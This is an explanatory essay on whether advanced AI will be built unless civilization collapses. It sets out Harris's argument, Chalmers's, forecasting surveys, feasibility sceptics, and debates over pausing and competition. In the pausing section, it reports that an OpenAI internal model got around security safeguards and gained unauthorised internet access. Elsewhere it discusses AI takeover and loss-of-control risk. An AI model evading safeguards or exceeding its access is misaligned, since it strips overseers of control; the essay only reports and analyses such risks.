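# Will advanced AI be built unless society collapses? Where optimists and pessimists agree and disagree

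## What does it mean to say that AI will be built unless society collapses?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Some people expect such systems to cure diseases and end poverty, while others expect them to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone. Many in both camps believe that people can build advanced AI and will do so unless something stops them. In short, they believe AI will arrive unless society collapses first. People who say this can mean several quite different things, and evidence against one claim is often irrelevant to the others.

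### Two doors

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, stated the belief very simply in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a June 2016 talk with more than six million views on TED's site. He asks the audience to imagine two doors. Behind door one, computer hardware and software stop getting better for some reason. Behind door two, they keep improving until people build machines smarter than humans, and those machines start to improve themselves.

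What could put the world behind door one? Harris names a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid impact (and, for a laugh, Justin Bieber as president). His point is that something "would have to destroy civilization as we know it." Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Intelligence is information processing in a physical system. Human brains consist of ordinary matter and they manage it, so a machine could too.
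2. People will keep improving their machines if they are at all able to, because they badly want what intelligence can get them, such as cures for Alzheimer's and cancer or a better understanding of the economy and the climate.
3. Only a catastrophe that destroyed civilization could stop this improvement for good.
4. Human beings do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it, so a machine that reaches the human level has a lot of room above it.

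Harris concludes that people will eventually build machines of superhuman intelligence unless such a catastrophe happens. He counts three assumptions, which are premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 comes from his description of door one, as does the phrase "unless society collapses".

Harris's argument does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. He says the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress will eventually lead to it, and he criticizes researchers who tell the public to relax because superhuman machines are 50 or 100 years off. Premise 3 therefore concerns a permanent stop. Harris asks how bad an event would have to be to prevent improvement "permanently, generation after generation." A ban that lapsed after twenty years would not refute his argument, and neither would a depression that shut laboratories for a decade. His list includes only events that happen to people against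 their will. Most objections to the inference start from his omission of a decision to stop.

Harris had made much the same case a year earlier in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), his answer to a question from the online magazine Edge about machines that think. He wrote that people will go on producing better computers "unless we destroy ourselves or meet our end some other way." Read literally, that is a stronger claim than the one in the talk, because it makes an exception only for extinction, whereas the talk also makes one for a collapse of civilization that leaves survivors.

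### Who disagrees about what

The four premises leave open whether the outcome would be good, so someone could accept them all and welcome it. Harris fears it would be bad. He thinks the slightest mismatch between the machines' goals and human goals could destroy humanity, and that even a perfectly obedient machine could cause mass unemployment, or a war set off by rumours that one country was about to have one.

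An optimist is someone who expects advanced AI to go well on balance once people build it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a worried optimist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the danger depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

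A pessimist thinks advanced AI has a substantial chance of leading to catastrophe if developers build it as they now plan to. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano co-invented a key technique behind ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

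The label "pessimist" describes a view about AI, not a temperament. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a bleak title, but its companion website, on a page headed *Are you just pessimistic?*, professes more enthusiasm for nuclear power, genetic engineering and most other technologies than the average person feels. The site predicts that AI researchers will eventually build machines far smarter than any human. It even says that humanity, given a lot more time, could put itself in a position to do this safely.

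Optimists and pessimists can agree on all of Harris's premises and disagree only about what comes after. Feasibility sceptics question the premises, because they doubt that people can build advanced AI at all, or can do so with present methods. Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, answered the same Edge question on his blog Rough Type by saying that thinking machines "aren't about to leap beyond us intellectually." Harris could grant this without changing his argument, because it concerns only the near future. Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist at MIT, wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that new technologies tend to grow exponentially until they run into limits, usually at about the time when the claims and warnings get loudest. If the limits on machine intelligence lie below the human level, steady progress may never reach that level. Because sceptics doubt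 that advanced AI will be built, they have no particular reason to side with either optimists or pessimists about its outcomes.

### Three claims about AI and collapse

"AI will be built unless society collapses" can be read as three separate claims, each of which needs its own name. Collapse could prevent advanced AI from being built, it could result from a decision to stop developing it, or it could eventually happen to a society that goes without it.

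The only-collapse claim is that nothing short of the breakdown of civilization would stop people from building advanced AI. This is Harris's premise 3. A person can hold it and still think that stopping would be great. Leahy and Gabe, who discussed pauses and moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, report that too many of them start from the view that "It would be great if AGI progress stopped, but that is infeasible." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly the same as advanced AI here.) Someone who thinks stopping is infeasible unless civilization collapses holds the only-collapse claim. But if stopping would be great, then it would not wreck society, and society would not need AI to get by, so the other two claims are false on this view.

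The prediction that people won't stop building AI is easy to confuse with the only-collapse claim, but it is weaker than saying that they can't stop unless society collapses. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, says that a halt would mean tracking all sales of GPUs (the chips that train AI models), monitoring every data centre, and being willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored one. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he doesn't call it impossible, and he ends by hoping that humanity may yet decide to live.

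The cost-of-halting claim is that a deliberate halt would require or cause the derailment of society. Enforcing a halt might require something terrible, such as a police state or a war over data centres, and people who fear this can point to Yudkowsky's list. A halt might also cause something terrible by accident, such as a depression after the large sum invested in AI is lost. Anthropic alone raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes as the largest stock market debut in history.

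A finance minister might accept only the cost-of-halting claim. She thinks the great powers could sign a ban next year and enforce it, so she rejects the only-collapse claim. She still opposes the ban because she expects it to bring down the banks and set off ten years of unrest. Over the following century, she thinks, the world would recover and do perfectly well without advanced AI.

The decline-without-AI claim is that a society without advanced AI will decline or collapse for other reasons. This is the reverse of Harris's order of events, because the trouble comes after AI fails to arrive. One possible source of trouble is background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI, which adds up over a long enough wait. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, by the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), comes close to this claim with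 a reversal of the title of the pessimists' book, "if no one builds it, everyone dies." Yet the same essay treats AI as rather easy to stop. wolajacy argues that progress depends on heavy investment and that markets are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which funding dries up. That could happen without civilization collapsing. The harm wolajacy has in mind comes from the lack of advanced AI, so the argument doesn't require the halt itself to be disruptive.

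People most often slide from one claim to another by treating a missed benefit as a decline. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", a passage that Eli Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei could be right about either adjective and wrong about the other. His reasons for "undesirable" are that authoritarian states must not get AI first and that the benefits are great. Neither is a claim that a world without AI would collapse. Harris comes closer to that claim. In his answer to Edge, he calls the prospect of not building AGI "nearly as scary" as building it, because superhuman intelligence could solve problems such as climate change and economic instability. He doesn't say how badly things would go if those problems stayed unsolved.

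### How bad is a collapse?

The meaning of all three claims depends on how we define "collapse". Here it means a lasting loss of the population, industry or institutions that a technological civilization needs. In a stagnation, technology and income stop growing but do not fall. A recession is a dip in output that reverses, usually within a year or two. An AI company may lose its funding in a recession, but a recession is not a collapse by any reasonable definition.

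A derailment is a disruption, such as a war, a pandemic, a depression or a ban, that pushes AI development off course for years or longer. Most imaginable derailments of AI would leave civilization intact. In the cost-of-halting claim, "derailing society" means pushing society at large off course, which would take more than a bad year on the stock market.

Harris's argument requires more than a collapse in this sense. A civilization could lose its industry, spend four centuries recovering, and then start making computers again, which would only postpone door two. Stagnation is also awkward for his argument, because he describes door one simply as hardware and software no longer getting better, and a comfortable society in permanent stagnation would fit that description without any disaster. Stagnation matters for the decline-without-AI claim too, since expecting living standards to level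 off without AI is a much milder view than expecting them to crash.

### Pausing, halting and switching off

In 2016 this was a distant prospect. By the end of 2026 AI models were doing part of the research that produces more capable models, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement, and companies had begun to hold back their own work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next model, and that he urged that the US government should have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. According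 to Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027*, proposals to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, were by then before Congress.

In that debate, people use the word "pause" to mean very different things. Strictly, a pause temporarily stops the development of more capable AI while existing systems stay in use, whereas a halt is a stop with no fixed end.

Anthropic's delay was less than either. It put off pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a language model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. UA.News notes that smaller-scale research inside the company continued. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous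 capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects the model underestimates the effect a little. Both assessments can be right, because a delay can change a company's place in the race without much changing when dangerous systems appear.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a fuller version, a "capability pause", in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One leading company stops all its frontier training runs, and possibly its small-scale research on capabilities too. (A run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP.) The company's staff move to safety research and product work, and training resumes if no other company follows. The most far-reaching version is the worldwide stop that the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Against SURA* (2026). He calls it a global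 pause, hopefully one that lasts decades, and says its supporters might also "fortify" it so that it lasts indefinitely, which would make it a halt.

People disagree about how likely a pause is to turn into a halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) argues that the risk is low because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. wolajacy thinks the lost momentum would be very hard to regain. Harris's premise 2 puts him closer to Grace, since he also thinks people won't leave something so valuable alone.

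People could keep using today's AI during a pause or a halt. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or to pause it for a time. A sceptical blogger replied in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would be convenient for a company earning billions of dollars, because its revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. Whatever Anthropic's motive, the point about revenue is correct for any stop that applies only to new and stronger models, since companies could keep selling their existing chatbots and coding tools. A law that also shut down existing systems would take away something businesses already depend on, so an estimate of its cost would not apply to a halt.

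## Do both sides agree that advanced AI can be built?

Most optimists and pessimists accept Harris's first premise, that a machine could be as intelligent as a person. In a 2023 experiment, two groups of forecasters gave almost the same chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100, even though their estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of more than 100. The best-known sceptics about whether advanced AI can be built mostly doubt a particular method or date, and few argue that no machine could ever be as intelligent as a person.

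### The argument from the brain

We know that general intelligence is possible because people have it. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb, and with it a person can learn chemistry or design a bridge. No known law of physics limits this ability to neurons.

The philosopher David Chalmers turned this thought into a careful argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues:

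1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than those of the companies now building AI. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a disaster or a decision not to. "Absent defeaters" is therefore a condition like "unless society collapses", but it covers many more events.

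Why think there will be AI at all? Chalmers offers an argument from emulation, which means simulating the workings of a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without planning ahead, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument doesn't depend on copying the brain, which matters because AI companies are instead training artificial neural networks on text and tasks.

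Someone who thinks AI is impossible in principle could deny that the brain is a machine. Dualists, for example, hold that a non-physical mind does the thinking. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued instead that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate. If Penrose is right, digital computers will never think as people do, but engineers might still build another device that uses the same physics.

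One could also deny that an emulated brain would be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating thinking on a computer doesn't produce thinking, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Chalmers avoids this objection by treating intelligence as a matter of behaviour. A machine that designed better drugs than any chemist would change the world whether or not it understood anything, so Searle's objection is no reason to doubt that advanced AI, as defined here, can exist.

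The remaining claim is that people will be able to build advanced AI. A sceptic can accept that the brain is a machine and that a copy of it would be intelligent, yet doubt that engineers will manage to make one. The brain's existence doesn't show when, or even whether, anyone will find an affordable way to do so. Similarly, the sun proves that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but physicists have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s and have not yet sold any electricity from one.

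The brain also provides little evidence about superintelligence, because it is an example of only human-level intelligence. Chalmers's argument from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he calls AI++, also requires that each generation of machines can design a better one. Someone who expects each improvement to be harder than the last could accept human-level AI and still reject the step to superintelligence.

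### An experiment with people who disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has tried twice to find out why experts on AI risk disagree with skilled generalists. In 2022 it ran a tournament on threats to humanity for domain experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. The participants had four months to talk and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

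The institute's second attempt, in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven of the 22 participants were "concerned" about AI. All eleven were domain experts recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The other eleven, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, were "sceptics". They were sceptical about the danger from AI, so they were not feasibility sceptics in the sense used here.

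Over eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. By the end each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed very little about whether powerful AI would be developed. The institute defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

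The two groups disagreed widely about the risk of existential catastrophe. The institute defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world's population stays below one million or its yearly output stays below $1 trillion. (This is far worse than a collapse as defined in the previous section.) The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

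The agreement on powerful AI comes from a forecast by 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed about risk. The institute did not seek out people who think that advanced AI can't be built, and such people rarely volunteer to spend eight weeks estimating its dangers. The result is good evidence that people can agree almost completely that advanced AI is feasible and still disagree about its risks, but it is weaker evidence that advanced AI is feasible.

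The forecast also goes further than Chalmers's argument. A 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 leaves a combined 10% chance that people can't build it, don't find out how within 77 years, or are delayed too long by a war, ban or depression.

Some sceptics qualified their answer. They argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that even if AI could do most cognitive tasks, a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. The institute also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics' reservations help to explain the gap.

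The typical sceptic expected AI to outdo people at nearly all economically useful thinking by the end of this century, but expected people to stay in charge for another 350 years after that. The institute says it can't yet explain this gap. The question's wording may be part of the reason. A reader who commented on the institute's summary asked whether AI would count as having "displaced" humans if people deferred to AI advisers that represented their interests, or slowly turned themselves into artificial intelligences. Participants who answered these questions differently would give different dates even if they expected the same advances in AI.

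The two groups' estimates were closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy. The concerned group expected most of that risk to fall before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. The sceptics' estimate for this century was very low, but they were not very optimistic about the long run.

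### What the larger surveys asked

Twenty-two people is a small sample, but larger surveys also find that most respondents expect advanced AI to arrive. Respondents disagree a lot about when, partly because of how the researchers worded their questions.

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had recently published in leading conferences or journals. Their combined forecast, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date in a similar survey a year earlier was 2060.

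The researchers also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116. It is puzzling that this is nearly 70 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, and they don't know why. Even a small change in the question's format could change the answers. When the researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance, the typical answer was 17 years away. When they gave respondents specific years and asked for probabilities, the 50% point was 34 years away.

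The questions also differed in whether they ruled out societal collapse. Before asking about high-level machine intelligence, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." They gave no such instruction before asking about the automation of labor.

To see what this assumption does, suppose a researcher thinks that there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 if science continues undisturbed. She also thinks there's a 20% chance of a major disruption before then, and that if one happened the chance of getting the machines by 2047 would fall to 10%. Her overall forecast is

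0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

The survey would record 50%. If she thought a major disruption was as likely as not, her overall forecast would be 30%, but the survey would still record 50%. The assumption hides any disagreement about how fragile civilization is, and it makes advanced AI look closer than respondents may think it is. Grace and colleagues point out that it might also explain part of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs, though respondents would have to be very pessimistic about the future for it to explain a gap of 70 years.

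The assumption has the same form as Harris's "unless". A researcher who answers "2047" is estimating when the machines will be feasible if nothing goes badly wrong, so her answer isn't evidence that only a major disruption would stop them. It is also unclear whether a treaty against advanced AI would count as a major negative disruption, since it would not affect most of science. Some respondents may have allowed for such a treaty, and others may not have thought about it.

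The surveys also can't show how many researchers think advanced AI will never arrive. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that always approaches 100% over time, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. A respondent who believed advanced AI was impossible could therefore only appear in the results as expecting it in the very distant future.

The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel of forecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, avoids this problem by asking separately whether AGI will be built and when. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile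 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the median expert also sees a 20% chance that it won't arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' medians to account for this gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

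Neither the Forecasting Research Institute nor its summary of the 2023 collaboration mentions an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, so participants presumably had to allow for wars, pandemics and bans. This makes their high numbers more impressive than those of the AI Impacts survey as predictions about the actual world. It also means that the remaining 20% includes people who think AGI is too hard, expect a catastrophe, expect governments to forbid it, or doubt that a panel of experts would reach agreement.

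### What the feasibility sceptics doubt

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published in 2024 by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and several colleagues, may be the most ambitious case against feasibility. They claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. They do not deny that the brain is a machine. They think that viewing human thought as computation is useful for science, but they object to concluding from this that engineers will soon build a thinking computer.

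Van Rooij and colleagues' proof concerns machine learning. Suppose an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. She wants a method that uses these examples to find, in a reasonable time, a program of limited size that behaves as a person might. The program only has to do slightly better than chance. The proof shows that she could use such a method to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts better than chance. That task is "NP-hard", which means that a fast way of doing it would give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that the engineer's method can't exist.

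The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, and the engineer would run into trouble if she had to learn from any possible data, including data designed to defeat her. But she only has to learn from human behaviour, which is full of patterns. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour contains the hard cases. They would also have to account for the fact that every learning system finds some patterns more easily than others, and that these may be the patterns that matter.

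Guerzhoy's reply seems right. People solve NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, every day because the cases that come up in practice are rarely the worst ones. The theorem also doesn't apply to brain emulation, which copies a mechanism instead of inferring one from examples of behaviour. And advanced AI, as defined here, only has to do cognitive work as well as people do, and it can do so in a completely alien way.

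The models of 2026 don't refute the theorem, but they show that it restricts engineers little in practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's finding that models could handle 15-minute tasks in February 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours. METR revised its tests between the two measurements, so the comparison is rough. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that such a model is a "decoy" that lacks real human cognition. They might be correct, but that wouldn't matter to a company that wants software written.

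Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a much narrower doubt. In an October 2024 talk, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that current approaches are incompatible with human-level intelligence, as Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports. He was referring to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. LeCun has spent years working on alternative designs meant to learn how the physical world works, which suggests he thinks machines can reach human-level intelligence.

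The forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* shares these doubts. It argues that today's models can't learn to see from video in anything like the way they learn from text, and that more data and computing power won't fix this. Yet it also grants that "everything will be solved eventually, barring catastrophe," which is close to Harris's view, even though the post's writer thinks the industry is badly overrating its products.

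Language models' progress on long software tasks since 2024 is evidence against the idea that they had already reached their limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress. It checked 38 predictions from the 2022 tournament that could be scored by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. But software is the easiest place for a language model to improve, because it consists of text and a computer can check whether it works. A model could become an excellent programmer and still be unable to learn from video as a child does. LeCun's doubt about current methods therefore remains reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect that researchers will fail to find better ones.

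Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to how both optimists and pessimists describe where AI is heading. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades as people found uses for them. They accept that AI will do more and more of the tasks people do now, but they don't think "superintelligence" is a useful way to think about what happens next.

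Narayanan and Kapoor argue that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power. In their view, what matters is power, the ability to change the world, and people have gained far more of it over the last few thousand years without any real change in their brains. They gained it through tools and institutions, and AI is another tool. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see little sense in comparing a future AI with an unaided human, because future humans will have AI too. They also think that many tasks limit how well anyone or anything can perform. Machines can be far better than people at chess, but elections depend partly on luck, so they predict that AI won't forecast them much better than trained people with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

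This argument works well against the idea that enough intelligence could predict or control anything. It works less well if AI systems act with little human direction, since a tool that makes its own plans doesn't simply add to its owner's power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can choose to keep control, which is a claim about policy and engineering more than about what machines can do.

Better scores on software tests don't refute people who expect rapid progress in the laboratory and slow change outside it. In June 2026 the United States government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under its export rules, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). It is less clear whether this counts against their view. Governments don't usually restrict electricity this way, but they have long restricted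 exports of other ordinary technologies, such as encryption software, so a technology can be both dangerous and normal.

### When, how fast and how far

Little support remains for the idea that advanced AI is impossible. METR describes the remaining debate as one about "how or when" people will achieve AGI, by which it means AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months. Optimists, pessimists and many critics of today's models can agree only that such AI is eventually possible.

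Amadori and colleagues sort experts' public statements about advanced AI into three "doctrines". Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. These two groups largely agree that superintelligence is feasible and may come within years, but they disagree about whether its makers could control it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power, and typically expect slower progress.

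The authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and for Conjecture, an AI safety company. They chose which statements to include, so their study can't be used to measure how common each doctrine is. Its most useful finding is that people with the most dramatic hopes for AI and people with the most dramatic fears often have nearly the same picture of the technology. Their views of it are closer to each other than to the view of somebody who expects AI to resemble electricity.

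The two sides disagree most visibly about the date, and forecasts keep changing. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reports that its forecast dates moved slightly earlier over the summer. The project uses a model to predict when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. That milestone is much easier to reach than outperforming skilled professionals in every office job, so it could come years earlier without contradicting the expert panel's median of 2050.

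People who agree on when advanced AI will be built can still disagree about how quickly it will advance. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument for this about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 60% within thirty years. Chalmers's argument allows for either speed, since he gives each step decades, but the difference would matter to a government trying to write safety rules.

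The expert panel is just as divided about how much impact AI will have. The institute asked panelists to compare AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier developments. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They gave a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans.

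These differences greatly affect forecasts of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert puts the chance by 2100 at 2%. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimate is 10%.

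## Would only a collapse stop AI from being built?

People might not build advanced AI even if they can. Engineers could probably dam the Strait of Gibraltar, as the German architect Herman Sörgel proposed in the 1920s, but almost nobody expects them to. Harris needs a further reason to think that only a catastrophe would stop people from building AI, and the usual reason is competition. Competition makes it hard for one company or country to stop alone, but it is a much weaker reason to think they couldn't all stop together. Advanced AI could also never be built even if nobody decides to stop it.

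### If it can happen, it will

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the classic argument from competition in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon produce greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," even if every government in the world were in deadly fear of it. His reason was that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

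Vinge also saw several routes to the same end. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might connect themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. A law against thinking machines would leave some of these routes open.

His argument requires a "someone else", a competitor who can build the technology and isn't covered by the ban. In 2026 there were few such competitors. In *On Inevitability*, the blogger Borretti (2026) counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. He asks how something inevitable could be so centralized.

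AI development may not stay so centralized. 80,000 Hours (2026) notes that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly trained with a fraction of the computing power. If methods keep improving, more groups will be able to build a given model each year, and a ban on large training runs will become easier to evade the longer it lasts. Vinge's argument is therefore weak against a ten-year ban on a handful of companies but much stronger against one meant to last for centuries.

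In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offers a more general argument, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease[s]", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could give them. Automating cognitive work is presumably an important capability, so the conjecture implies that people will eventually build advanced AI if it is possible.

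A collapse of civilization is one way for development to cease, but a treaty might also end AI research while medicine, physics and the rest of engineering carried on. If "development" means work on AI, it would then have ceased, and the conjecture is compatible with a peaceful halt. If the word means technological development in general, the conjecture implies that somebody would build advanced AI despite the treaty. That would be true only if no ban on a single technology can last forever, which is the point in dispute. The conjecture also has no timetable. Bostrom has argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would make no sense if people couldn't affect when each one arrives.

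### Why neither side slows down

A small game shows how competition could keep AI development going even if nobody likes the result. Two developers, A and B, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for A and B, in that order.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

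If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and B is in the same position. So they both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

80,000 Hours describes the same trap in the AI industry. While a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

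Automated research could make the trap worse. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month. But if a competitor had AI that could do all of the competitor's research, thousands of copies might do several months' work during the pause. In the table, A's reward for racing while B slows down would rise from 4 to perhaps 10.

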